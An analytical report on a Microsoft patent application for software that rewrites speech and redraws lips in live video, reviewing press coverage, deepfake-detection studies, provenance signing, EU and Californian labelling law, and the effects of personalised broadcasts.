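Many of the thirteen reports share a source, so they are weaker evidence of a worldwide reaction than their number and five languages suggest. InternetUA and Finance.ua have the same wrong date and the same imaginary rallies, so they count with ZN.ua's as a single report. ZN.ua's report follows Patentlyze closely. InternetUA explains an AI agent in the same words as Patentlyze, as software that can make decisions on its own, and lists the two jobs of the generative AI system in the same order.

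Only three or four of the thirteen reports are independent evidence of what the application contains. Patentlyze, Harrison Dupré and Mark each give quotations or details that suggest they worked from the document, and Sims may have done so too. These accounts agree on the central points: the AI agent, the profile, the replaced words and the redrawn lips. Reports from bdnews24 and Sina add almost no further evidence, because each would have repeated Futurism's account whether or not it was right. DoNews is the extreme case, since a model can produce another report with almost no effort and without anyone having a view on the subject.

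The concerns in the coverage are somewhat more independent than the facts. Sims's concern about scammers and El Khyat's about video evidence don't appear on Patentlyze's page, so the writers must have thought of them or found them elsewhere. Several journalists reached similar conclusions about authenticity, which is modest evidence that the application prompts that concern. The evidence for a privacy concern is much weaker. IBTimes UK named privacy in its summary, but Patentlyze, TechSpot and InternetUA all described a profile of the viewer without objecting to it.

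These were also the reactions of professional technology writers. TechSpot, bdnews24, Sina, El Khyat, both Ukrainian reports, DoNews and Mark quote no outside experts, broadcasters or people who speak in public. Readers left 14 comments under Sims's article and three under Benchmark.pl's, too few to show what the public thinks. People who stutter would have been an obvious group to ask, since Harrison Dupré reported that the system could erase stutters and speech impediments. bdnews24 quoted nobody who stutters, though it listed stutters first among the things viewers might soon filter out.

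## Whether viewers could tell that live video had been changed

Sims (TechSpot), InternetUA and El Khyat all worried that viewers could mistake edited speech for the original. Sims also pointed out that the first claim doesn't mention telling viewers which words the software changed, or why. Researchers have often tested whether people notice altered video. El Khyat's main concern was the effect on video's standing as evidence, which is harder to measure.

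### Why live video has seemed trustworthy

People trusted live video partly because nobody had time to alter it. A skilled editor used to need hours to change one spoken sentence convincingly. Viewers of a live speech might distrust the camera angle or the commentary, but they could assume that the words were the speaker's own. With software, a delay of a few seconds is long enough to change those words.

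Viewers at home wouldn't notice the four-second delay, because they have no undelayed picture to compare it with and ordinary internet streams often run several seconds behind the event anyway. In a two-way call, four seconds of silence after every question would be obvious, so Microsoft's proposal matters more for one-way broadcasts than for conversations.

### What people notice

In the experiment closest to Microsoft's proposal, Cai, Hayat and colleagues (2023) built *AV-Deepfake1M*, a dataset of more than a million clips, three quarters of them fake. For the fakes, ChatGPT chose words to replace, insert or delete to reverse the speaker's meaning, and other models generated the matching voice and lip movements. The rest of each clip stayed real.

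The researchers then showed a sample to 25 people with experience of video manipulation. These viewers classified 68.6% of the clips correctly, when guessing would have given about 50%. They could seldom locate the false words, scoring 1.9 out of 100 on a test that required the stretch they marked to overlap substantially with the true one. They also had the clue that a reversed meaning can sound odd in context. Microsoft's viewers would often lack that clue, because a missing "um" doesn't sound odd.

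Several experiments from 2026 tested larger changes:

- Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, replaced all the speech in clips lasting less than seven seconds and showed them to ten people. In some clips they also redrew the lips with Wav2Lip, a program from 2020.
- Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed muted five-second clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities.
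- Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, interviewed 80 people in person, 31 of them with normal hearing, about 30 clips each.
- *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports 780 judgements of real and deepfake videos.

| Experiment | What the fake clips contained | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | New speech, original lips | 87–88% | 8% |
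| Zong and colleagues | New speech, redrawn lips | 35–37% | 8% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Lips redrawn by LatentSync, no sound | 45% | 27% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Wholly generated video, no sound | 53% | 24% |
| Pasternak and colleagues, hearing participants | Altered voice, original picture | 90% | 11% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfakes of various kinds | 72% | 21% |

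The last column matters because a suspicious viewer catches more fakes just by calling more clips fake. The students who caught 45% of the LatentSync clips also rejected 27% of the real clips from the same collection, so the edits raised the rate of "fake" answers by only 18 percentage points. The students were effectively unable to tell real footage from one of the wholly generated sets, in which a model continued the first frame of a real video. They answered "fake" 25% of the time for that set and 24% of the time for real footage.

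Zong's result is the most relevant to Microsoft's design. Viewers caught nearly nine in ten clips when only the sound had been changed, but little more than a third when a six-year-old program had also redrawn the mouth. Matching the lips removes the clue that people rely on most. Smoother sound also makes changes harder to notice. In *Detecting the Undetectable* (2025), 17 listeners found it harder to notice words that a model had filled in than words pasted from another recording.

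Pasternak's participants did much better, correctly judging between 84% and 87% of clips with an altered voice and picture across groups with different levels of hearing. Their interviews averaged 47 minutes, which gave them time to look closely and explain each decision, and the fakes were made with different software. Zong's percentages are also imprecise because there were only ten viewers. Careful people can probably catch many lip-synced fakes, but their success seems to depend heavily on the software and the time available.

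Viewers of a live speech would have less time than any of these participants and no reason to look for edits. Their confidence would also be a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people were less accurate on deepfakes than on real videos but equally confident about both.

Altered speech is particularly hard for deaf viewers to detect. In Pasternak's experiment, the 17 deaf participants without cochlear implants caught only 41% of the clips in which just the voice was fake. Microsoft's system would also change the lips, so a lip-reader would see the replacement words and have no original sound to compare them with.

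### What automatic detectors catch

Software can detect traces that people can't, and it does this well on short clips. *AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) expanded the earlier dataset to two million clips and added the kinds of damage that streaming causes, such as low picture quality, dropped frames and stuttering sound. The researchers then ran a public contest, in which the winning detector scored 97.8 on AUC, the percentage chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50.

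Marking where the edit began and ended was harder, and the best score was 67.2 out of 100. One older program had scored 96.3 on a previous dataset at a fairly lenient standard, but scored only 14.0 on the new one.

The contest's main test clips last 8.4 seconds on average, so a changed word fills a fair part of each. In a long recording, the change can go undetected. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, tested their company's audio detector on 5.6 million recordings. It caught 99.6% of fully synthetic speech, but only 31% to 37% of recordings in which an editing program had changed just one word. When the changed part made up less than a tenth of the recording, it caught 2.4%. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's failures, so these figures are credible.

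The test recordings came from *PartialEdit* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which had already shown that detectors trained on older partial fakes failed on this kind of edit. Setting the company's detector to flag more recordings as fake wouldn't have solved the problem, because it rated most of the fakes it missed as almost certainly real.

Checking a broadcast in short pieces could make brief edits easier to detect, but it would also raise many false alarms. In the earlier worked example, the replacement "all of you" lasted 0.6 seconds, which is 6% of a ten-second recording but 30% of a two-second one. At that 30% share, the detector caught about 63% of single-word edits. It also wrongly flagged 4.3% of real clips from social media. At that rate, checking an hour of broadcast as 1,800 two-second pieces would raise about 77 false alarms. Software built to locate edits should do better,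 but it faces the same trade-off between catching short edits and avoiding false alarms.

Detection would depend heavily on how Microsoft built its system. In the test, the detector caught every single-word edit when the whole file had passed through the editing program's neural codec, which compresses and rebuilds sound with AI. It was evidently responding to traces of the codec rather than to the changed word. If Microsoft's system rebuilt the entire soundtrack this way, a detector might easily show that the software had been running but not whether it had changed anything.

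#### Unfamiliar software and poor recordings

Detectors do worse on fakes from programs that weren't represented in their training data. In *AV-FABLE*, Huang, Au and colleagues (2026) placed brief edits in otherwise real videos with a median length of 88 seconds. Their detector's AUC fell from 96.0 to 79.4 on fakes from unfamiliar programs, and its score for locating edits fell from 91.3 to 49.1. The typical edit lasted about nine seconds, far longer than a replaced word. The detector that Zong and colleagues built to compare sound with lip movement dropped from 95.8% accuracy on their main test to 82.8% on fakes from a lip-sync program that wasn't represented in its training data.

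High scores on familiar data can also be misleading. According to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025), in one widely used dataset, clips with fake sound begin with a few milliseconds of silence that real clips lack, and detectors learn to identify fakes by that silence. Such detectors could miss a broadcaster's edits, which would not have it.

Detectors also catch fewer fakes when the sound is noisy or compressed. In Selvarajan and colleagues' tests, the detector caught 83% of partly fake recordings with clean sound but 56% of those with both noise and echo, which are common at live events. It caught 79% of fakes collected from social media platforms, which had compressed the files.

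Retraining can fix part of this weakness. Shykula and colleagues retrained a detector on videos from one newer generator, and its AUC rose above 93 on three of four commercial generators it hadn't trained on. It didn't improve on the fourth. If Microsoft ever sold its system, it could give detector makers plenty of samples to train on, but criminals using modified software wouldn't supply them.

### Doubt about real footage

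The experiments also show that suspicion without good evidence makes people reject true recordings. In those listed in the table, people called between 8% and 27% of real clips fake. The figure was 30% among Pasternak's deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, and these errors accounted for most of the gap between their accuracy and that of hearing people. Participants in these tests were looking for fakes, so the results don't measure how often people reject real news footage at home.

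Pasternak and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that warnings about deepfakes can make viewers more likely to call an authentic clip fake without making them better at spotting deepfakes.

Public figures could exploit that doubt by dismissing a damaging but genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". The best-known test, *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), gives this only partial support. It reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed true reports of a scandal as misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but the tactic largely failed when people had seen it on video. This is evidence against El Khyat's fear, but the experiments predate the video generators whose output Shykula's students could barely distinguish from reality, so the result may not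 hold today.

Microsoft's system could make such denials more believable. At present, a politician who disowns a recording has to suggest that somebody forged it. If live editing became common, the politician could instead say that the viewer's own software had changed the words. The excuse would be easiest to believe for a single disputed word, because both people and detectors are worst at spotting changes that small.

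### Fraud on live calls

Criminals already exploit people's trust in live video. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to the fraudsters. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had used public recordings to prepare the fake footage before the call.

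Some gangs alter their video during live calls. In October 2024, Hong Kong police announced 27 arrests over a romance scam that had taken about US$46 million. The scammers used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls.

Microsoft's idea would add little to calls like these, though Sims suggested it could take fraud "to new levels". Scammers already say the words they want the victim to hear, so the software only has to change their face and voice, and it doesn't need to wait for a word to finish. Microsoft's delay of several seconds would make the conversation worse.

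The new danger is that someone could alter a real person's speech at a real event. An attacker who controlled a copy of a company's results broadcast could change one figure and leave everything else authentic, including the speaker, the room and the audience's questions. Viewers who checked whether the event was happening would find that it was. The attacker would still have to get people to watch the altered copy, and people would soon discover the change from the correct figure in the company's written results.

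### When the viewer has asked for the edit

In all of these experiments, the participants didn't know whether a clip was fake. A viewer who turns on translation or a filter for "um" and "y'all" knows that the software is changing the speech, so a low detection rate doesn't show that the viewer was deceived. These features are supposed to make edits that nobody notices.

A viewer who knows the filter is on still doesn't know which words it has changed, and Cai and colleagues' experienced viewers almost never located the edits. This matters little if the software removes only filler words, but a great deal if it also corrects "misspoken" ones. A viewer who hears a minister promise a billion pounds can't tell whether the minister said "billion" or the software inserted it, unless the system marks the change or lets the viewer hear the original.

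The research on suspicion probably applies here too. A notice that some words may have been changed resembles the general warnings that make people doubt authentic clips, because it gives viewers reason to doubt every word without telling them which ones were changed. People who want to rely on a speech, such as reporters or investors, would have good reason to turn the filter off.

Automatic detectors detect traces of synthetic sound and pictures. A requested edit could leave the same traces as a fraudulent one, so detectors can't show whether anyone agreed to it. If millions of people watched harmlessly filtered streams, a detector's warning would become weaker evidence of deceit.

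A viewer who had agreed to the filter might also record ten seconds of a filtered speech and post it online, where other people would see it without knowing about the filter or consenting to it. To them it would look like an ordinary clip of a real event, and the low detection rates would apply in full. The same is true of anyone whose employer or broadcaster had set the profile for them, which the quoted part of claim 1 doesn't rule out.

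## Whether a saved original or a label would protect viewers

If viewers can't detect an edit, someone else has to reveal it. Microsoft's application includes one measure that could help, the "ground truth" recording of the unedited speech. Technology companies and broadcasters have separately developed signed data that travels with a video and records its origin and edits. European and Californian laws also require labels or hidden marks on some altered video.

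### The ground truth recording

The single dependent claim that Patentlyze found most likely adds the recording to the translation claim. That would fit TechSpot's report that only the translation system keeps the original, and it would mean that no claim on replacing "y'all" or a misspoken figure includes a saved original.

bdnews24's *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* gives a broader account, in which the recording is a general remedy for misuse. The application's longer description gives this some support. According to Mark's summary, the system keeps the original while the audience receives the modified feed, and nothing limits this to translation. bdnews24 also calls the recording an "official record", but no report mentions an outside body that would hold or certify it.

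Even the claim that includes the recording doesn't oblige Microsoft to keep one. If the examiner refuses the broad translation claim and allows only the narrower version with the saved original, the patent could give competitors a reason to delete the original, because doing so would avoid infringement.

The reports are vague about who would hold the recording. Huanqiu's report on Sina has the device keeping it, while Mark writes only that the system keeps it separately. The software could run in several places, and the value of a saved original depends on which one:

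- If a viewer's phone makes the edits, the broadcaster still has the unedited stream, and so does everyone who watched without the filter. The phone's copy is mainly a convenience.
- If a camera makes the edits before transmission, its copy may be the only original in existence, and the camera's owner decides who sees it.
- If a cloud service makes the edits, its operator probably holds the original, and viewers depend on that company's rules for access and deletion.

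Small devices have limited storage. An hour of high-definition video at 5 megabits a second takes 2.25 gigabytes, so a pair of glasses would soon have to delete old recordings or send them elsewhere. None of the reports mentions how long the system would keep recordings.

No report describes a way for viewers to play the original or see a list of changes. Engineers use "ground truth" to mean the reference data that developers check a model's output against, so the inventors may have wanted the recording for the software's use.

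Showing viewers the changes would be technically easy, because the system would already have the list of changed words and the original speech. A phone could underline the changed words in the captions and play the original speech when the viewer tapped them.

### When the edited version circulates

In a report on Sina, Huanqiu described a sound objection from outsiders, who fear that an edited stream could easily cause confusion once it spread, even with the original on file.

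A saved original can settle a dispute about altered speech, but only after somebody has raised one. Suppose software changes a minister's "million" to "billion" and a viewer posts the clip. The people who see it don't know that an original exists, let alone whose phone or server it is on. A journalist who suspects an edit has to find an unedited copy, locate the same moment and publish a correction, which has to reach the people who saw the clip.

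A saved original may not even settle what was said if both sides produce a recording. A minister who regretted saying "billion" could use the same kind of software to make a false "original" with "million" in it. A file alone doesn't prove when it was recorded or whether anyone has changed it since, so people need some way to check both.

According to Huanqiu, Futurism says the technology is useful for accessibility and translation, but that developers can't release it without working out how to verify video and disclose edits.

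### How signed provenance data works

Provenance data is signed information, attached to a video, that records where the video came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The group's public name for the data is Content Credentials.

The camera first computes a hash of the video, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It then signs the hash with a secret key stored in a protected chip. A certificate links the key to the camera's maker or owner, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature.

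An ordinary signature covers a finished file, so signing a live stream takes extra steps. Streaming services already cut video into segments a few seconds long, so the camera or the broadcaster's equipment can sign each segment as it appears. The segments also need signed sequence numbers. Otherwise, someone could remove the segment containing the word "not" and every remaining segment would still pass the check.

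The broadcaster then adds a logo and compresses the picture, and each change produces a new hash. Its software therefore checks the camera's signature, writes a new record that lists the changes and refers back to the camera's record, and signs the result. If Microsoft's software ran at the broadcaster, it could add an entry for each replaced word. If each segment lasted two seconds, the edit in the earlier example would affect one or two segments, and the record could show the rest of the speech as unaltered by AI.

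Finally, the viewer's player recomputes the hash of each segment and compares it with the signed one. It also checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. If both checks pass, the player can display a symbol that opens the list of edits.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the video since, but not that the record is complete or that the speaker told the truth. A broadcaster could hide an edit by leaving it out of the record and still produce a valid signature, although the signature would identify the broadcaster as the signer.

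### Edits on the viewer's device

Signature checking fails when the viewer's own phone or glasses change the words. The broadcast arrives with a valid signature and the player checks it, but the software then redraws the speaker's mouth, so the video on the screen no longer matches the signed hash.

The developer could handle this in three ways. The player could keep showing the broadcaster's symbol, which would be the worst choice because it would mark as authentic words the broadcaster never sent. The player could remove the symbol, which would be accurate but make the edited speech look like the great majority of online video, which has no provenance data. Or the phone could sign a new record that lists its own edits and refers back to the broadcast.

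The third option is the best, but it requires other people to trust the phone. In 2025, C2PA opened a programme that checks whether products follow its rules and protect their keys, and only approved products can get certificates from its trusted issuers. A phone maker could seek that approval. An attacker who ran modified software would produce a video without a record, and viewers couldn't distinguish it from other videos without one.

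A signed record on the phone also does little for the person watching, who already knows the filter is on. It matters when that person shares a clip, but the record is often lost then. A screen recording doesn't include it, and many platforms delete such data when they process uploads. In October 2025, Washington Post journalists uploaded an AI-made video with its Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube showed viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to find out.

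C2PA lets publishers add an invisible watermark, a pattern in the sound or picture that can survive copying and lead back to the stored record. The watermark helps with copied clips if the platform or the viewer's software checks for it.

### Microsoft's part in the standard

Microsoft founded C2PA in February 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic, a company that authenticates photographs. It had already worked with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the *New York Times* on Project Origin, which aimed to let audiences check that news came from its stated publisher. Microsoft therefore knew about this kind of safeguard more than four years before it filed its application in April 2025.

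None of the reports mentions provenance data in the application. This is only weak evidence about what Microsoft would build, because most of the reports are short and a patent applicant does not have to describe every safeguard a product might have.

C2PA's rules for live video are recent. Version 2.3 of its specification, from around the start of 2026, offers two methods. The first puts a complete signed record in every segment. The second puts a record at the start of the stream to introduce a temporary key, which then signs a much shorter message in each segment. The second method uses less data, which matters when a segment lasts only two seconds.

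Equipment has followed more slowly. In 2025 Sony announced the PXW-Z300, which it described as the first camcorder to put C2PA signatures in video files. Signing a stream also achieves little unless the viewer's player checks the signature. A broadcaster could adopt the standard in 2026, and most of its viewers might still see no symbol.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 50(2), providers must ensure that their systems mark synthetic sound, images and video in a form that other software can detect. Under Article 50(4), deployers must tell people that content is a deepfake by the time they first see or hear it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people,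 objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The provider's duty has an exception for software that assists with standard editing, or that doesn't substantially alter the material or its meaning. Removing "um" has a good chance of qualifying. Changing "million" to "billion" alters the meaning, so it almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Translation is harder to classify because it should preserve the meaning but replaces the whole voice and most of the mouth movements. A provider would be unwise to rely on the exception for translation.

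Article 50(4) has no matching exception for standard editing. A broadcaster that removed an "um" would have to argue that the result wasn't a deepfake, because it gave no false impression of what the speaker said.

| Who makes the edit | Duty of the software's provider | Duty of the person or company using it |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster | Mark the output, unless the exception applies | Tell viewers if the result is a deepfake |
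| A platform running the software itself | The same, and the platform may also be the provider | The same as a broadcaster |
| A viewer using their own glasses privately | Mark the output, unless the exception applies | None |

A notice at the start of a programme wouldn't reach people who tuned in halfway through, so a broadcaster would probably need a permanent symbol or repeated notices. The European Commission's first draft of a voluntary labelling code, from December 2025, proposed a disclaimer at the start of real-time deepfakes and, where feasible, an icon that stayed on screen throughout. Satire and evidently fictional or artistic works can use a less intrusive notice, but a news programme couldn't use that exception for a minister's speech.

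Captions come under a separate rule. Mark reports that Microsoft's system could modify them, and Article 50 requires deployers to disclose AI-altered text published to inform people about matters of public interest. A publisher is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, but those conditions would be difficult to meet within ten seconds. The exemption doesn't cover altered sound or video.

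If a video platform ran the software on a broadcaster's stream, it would be a deployer with the same duty to inform viewers. If it only hosted a stream that the broadcaster had already edited, Article 50 wouldn't require it to add a label. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks from their services, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. It is less clear who the deployer would be if the platform supplied the filter and each viewer chose whether to turn it on.

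The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so someone who filtered a lecture through their own glasses for their own use wouldn't have to disclose anything. The provider would still have to mark the output. The personal exemption wouldn't cover an employer that supplied the glasses and set the filter for a staff meeting. It would probably cover a viewer who posted a filtered clip for friends, but probably not a professional commentator who posted the same clip. The law therefore leaves a gap where Huanqiu's objection applies, when someone who knows about the filter passes an edited stream to people who don't.

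Article 50's duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed only the article's requirement that providers mark their systems' output. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before August. That extension has expired, and it wouldn't have covered a system Microsoft hasn't released. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

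### A Californian rule

The United States has no general federal law requiring labels on altered video. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the state legislature postponed it from January. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users or visitors.

These companies must let users add a visible label to content that the system has created or altered. They must also put a hidden mark in content that the system has created, and provide a free tool that can detect it. The mark must identify the company, the system and the time of creation. Microsoft could argue that a speech with one replaced word is altered, not created, and so needs no hidden mark.

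The visible label is optional for the user, so it protects the wider audience only if the user chooses to add it. The act also exempts services that provide only television, streaming, films or games not made by users. A broadcaster's own app might be exempt, but a general-purpose Microsoft phone app probably wouldn't be.

### What labels do to belief

Altered speech can still influence viewers when a label tells them that software has changed it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, and warned some of them beforehand that the video was fake. Most participants still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. This was true even of people who believed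 the warning.

The warning in those experiments was specific and came before the video, so it was clearer than a small icon on a live stream. The researchers acknowledge that how they framed the task may explain some of the effect. Participants who are shown a video and then asked about it may assume they are supposed to use it. The confessions were also far more dramatic than most edits to a speech, so the results don't show how much a changed figure would influence people who had seen a label.

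Labels can also reduce belief in things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, though the effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. If a label appeared on a speech from which software had removed two filler words, viewers could similarly conclude that the whole speech was artificial.

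Provenance data has a related problem. For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information often made them doubt deceptive posts, as its designers intended, but incomplete or invalid provenance also made them disbelieve honest posts. A phone that invalidated the broadcaster's signature every time it removed an "um" could therefore damage trust in a speech whose meaning it hadn't changed.

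These results favour a label that identifies the edit over a general warning about AI. From "Software replaced 'million' with 'billion'", a viewer would learn which word to disregard and what the speaker really said. Earlier research on misinformation found that corrections work better when they supply the right information than when they only retract the wrong information. The ground truth recording could supply the right information immediately if Microsoft gave viewers access to it. Such a label would suit changes to figures or disputed phrases better than the removal of filler words, because a viewer who turned on the filter to avoid "um" wouldn't want a notice each time the speaker said it.

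## When each viewer hears a different version of the same speech

If a label tells viewers that software replaced "million" with "billion", they know what the speaker said but not which word their neighbours heard. IBTimes UK raised the possibility of viewers hearing different versions directly under its headline, and Harrison Dupré wrote that the filtering would work on a "highly-personalized level". bdnews24's *Microsoft patent proposes AI tool to rewrite speech in live broadcasts* warns of "personalised information bubbles" and attributes the concern to Futurism.

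The coverage mixes the concern that viewers would no longer share a single version of what a speaker said with the concern that they would stop hearing things they disagree with. A filter could easily cause one without the other. For example, changing a single number for half the audience would give viewers different versions of the speech without shielding anyone from views they disagree with.

Both concerns come from the viewer profile, which claim 1 requires. If the software made the same changes for everyone, the whole audience would hear the same altered speech. Even two people with identical profiles might hear different words if their phones edited the speech separately, because generative models often produce different answers to the same request and an internet search can return different pages a second later.

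### What people share when they watch the same speech

People who watch the same speech hear the same words and know that the others heard them too. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The political scientist Michael Chwe wrote a book about common knowledge, *Rational Ritual* (2001), and summarised it in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015), which Henry Farrell posted on the website Good Authority.

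Chwe gives the example of a protest march that millions of people would each join, but only if a million others came too. Telling each of them privately isn't enough, because they still wouldn't know whether the others had heard. The organisers need an announcement that people know others have heard too. Chwe has described the Super Bowl as an event that works this way, since its viewers know that everyone else is watching.

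An announcement can matter even when everyone already knows what is being announced. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think nobody else does. Once one student says it aloud, they all know that the others know.

A political promise also depends on many people hearing the same thing. A voter who remembers the figure a minister promised can do little with it alone. An opposition politician who quotes the figure relies on the audience recognising it, and the minister has a reason to keep the promise because many people heard it and know that others did.

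Chwe also describes an experiment by Eric Arias in San Bartolomé Quialana, a rural community in Mexico. Arias played people an audio soap opera that argued against violence towards women. It had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it on a CD player at home, but it did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The content was the same, so the public setting seems to have mattered. However, the experiment covered only one community, and people who hear a programme together may also discuss it afterwards, which could explain part of the difference.

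People are fairly good at recognising when an event is public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), 57 participants watched cartoons in which two security guards saw someone spill coffee in a library. The researchers asked them whether one guard had good reason to believe a statement with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5% of participants said yes. When each guard was hidden from the other, 17.5% still said yes, although the guard had no reason to think the other had seen anything.

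A personalised broadcast would look like a public event, with the same speaker on the same channel at the same time, but each viewer would hear a different version of the speech. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test broadcasts, but their results suggest that viewers would still assume everyone had heard what they heard. At first, the main effect would probably be misplaced confidence, with two people arguing about a speech and each thinking the other had misheard or was lying. If filters became common and people learned to expect them, even viewers who had never turned one on would become less confident that others had heard the same words.

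### One sentence in eight versions

Suppose a minister says, "We will spend, um, £40 million on buses, and y'all can hold me to that," but the department's published plan says £30 million. Each viewer's software could remove the "um", change the figure to £30 million, and replace "y'all". Since it could make any combination of these edits, or none, viewers could hear eight different versions of the sentence.

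| Edit | Effect on the promise | What viewers could later disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "um" | None | Whether the minister hesitated before giving the figure |
| Replace "y'all" with "all of you" | None | Whether the minister talks like a local |
| Change £40 million to £30 million | Cuts it by a quarter | What the minister promised |

Four of the eight versions contain £40 million and four contain £30 million, so there are only two versions of the promise. Ten optional edits would give 1,024 versions of the speech, but still only two promises if nine of the edits removed filler words. The number of versions is a poor measure of harm, because changing one figure damages a shared record more than deleting a hundred "ums".

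The filter would cause arguments even if only a small minority of viewers used it. If a tenth of the audience heard the corrected figure, there would be an 18% chance that two randomly chosen viewers had heard different figures (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In a random group of five, the chance that not everyone had heard the same figure would be about 41%. Friends and relatives may well use similar settings, which would make disagreement among them rarer, but if a whole family heard £30 million, nobody in it would be able to point out the mistake.

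Now suppose the department spends £30 million. Viewers who heard the original £40 million say the minister broke a promise, while those who heard the corrected £30 million say the minister kept it. Both groups remember correctly what they heard and can play a recording from their own device. Newspapers would presumably print £40 million, because their reporters were in the room or used the unfiltered broadcast. That would limit the damage among people who believed the reports, but someone who had seen the minister's lips form the word "thirty" might think the newspaper was wrong.

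The application partly supports this example, since its target words include "misspoken" ones and it proposes instant fact-checking. But no report on the application describes giving people different figures according to their age or location. A viewer's profile is more obviously useful for languages and slang. If Microsoft built fact-checking into a product, it would more likely be a setting that was either on or off, so viewers would hear a filtered or an unfiltered version rather than one of dozens of personalized versions of the facts.

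### Existing broadcasts that differ between viewers

Broadcasters already send different versions of the same event to different people. Subtitles and dubbing change the language, and many channels interrupt national programmes for regional news. Live streams on platforms such as YouTube can also reach viewers at different times, with delays of 15 to 60 seconds, according to O'Reilly's *The State of Video*, a chapter on streaming technology. One household may therefore hear the neighbours cheer a goal before seeing it.

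The technique closest to Microsoft's is virtual advertising in televised sport. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Now you see it... now you don't* (2019), a law firm's guide, defines it as inserting advertising that isn't physically present at a live event into the event's broadcast. According to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, the broadcaster of a football match splits the live stream into one feed for each market, and software replaces the pixels showing the boards around the pitch with advertisements for that market.

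Football broadcasts have shown different advertisements to different viewers for years. When England played Costa Rica in Leeds in June 2018, the boards around the pitch advertised British companies. Viewers in the Americas saw one set of replacement advertisements, and viewers in Asia, Australasia and parts of Europe saw another. The Drum's *ITV and FA tested virtual stadium perimeter ads during England game* (2018) included the words "no one noticed" in its headline. Germany's Bundesliga also approved replacing the boards on screen. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, viewers in Germany would see the real boards and viewers abroad would see advertisements for their own markets.

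More people noticed the substituted advertisements at the 2024 European Championship in Germany. Fans wondered why the stadium showed international advertisements while people at home saw German ones, and on television one player seemed to vanish into a board while fetching the ball from the goal. The trade publication invidis (2024) reported that many media outlets investigated and that the explanation surprised many fans. Early systems in Germany needed panels that sent infrared signals to the cameras, but the 2024 system used AI to place the advertisements. Dreamwall, a Belgian company that supplies such overlays, says 900,000 viewers saw advertisements that weren't in the stadium when Belgium played the United States in Atlanta on 28 March 2026.

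These cases show that large audiences can watch different versions of the same match for years without much harm. Supporters rarely argue about which company's name was on an advertising board, and everyone still sees the same goals. The precedent would be much more worrying if the software changed the play.

| Practice | What differs | Who gets the same version | How a viewer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
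| Subtitles | Text on the picture | Everyone using the same subtitles | The text is visible, and the original voice usually remains |
| Dubbing | The voice | Everyone using the same dub | The lips and voice don't match |
| Regional news | The whole programme | Everyone in the region | The programme names the region |
| Replaced boards | Advertisements | Usually a whole country or group of countries | By comparing the picture with the stadium or another feed |
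| Microsoft's word replacement | The speaker's words and lips | Perhaps nobody else | Only if the system reveals its edits |

Individual targeting is not entirely new either. Lewis Silkin notes that virtual boards can show different advertisements "even to different viewers", and that regulation has yet to catch up. Microsoft's proposal adds a combination of features: the software would change what the speaker says, could do so separately for each viewer, and need not leave a visible sign. Dubbing also changes the words, but viewers can see that the lips don't match, and everyone who watches the French dub hears the same sentences and can argue about them.

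### Whether personalised media separate their audiences

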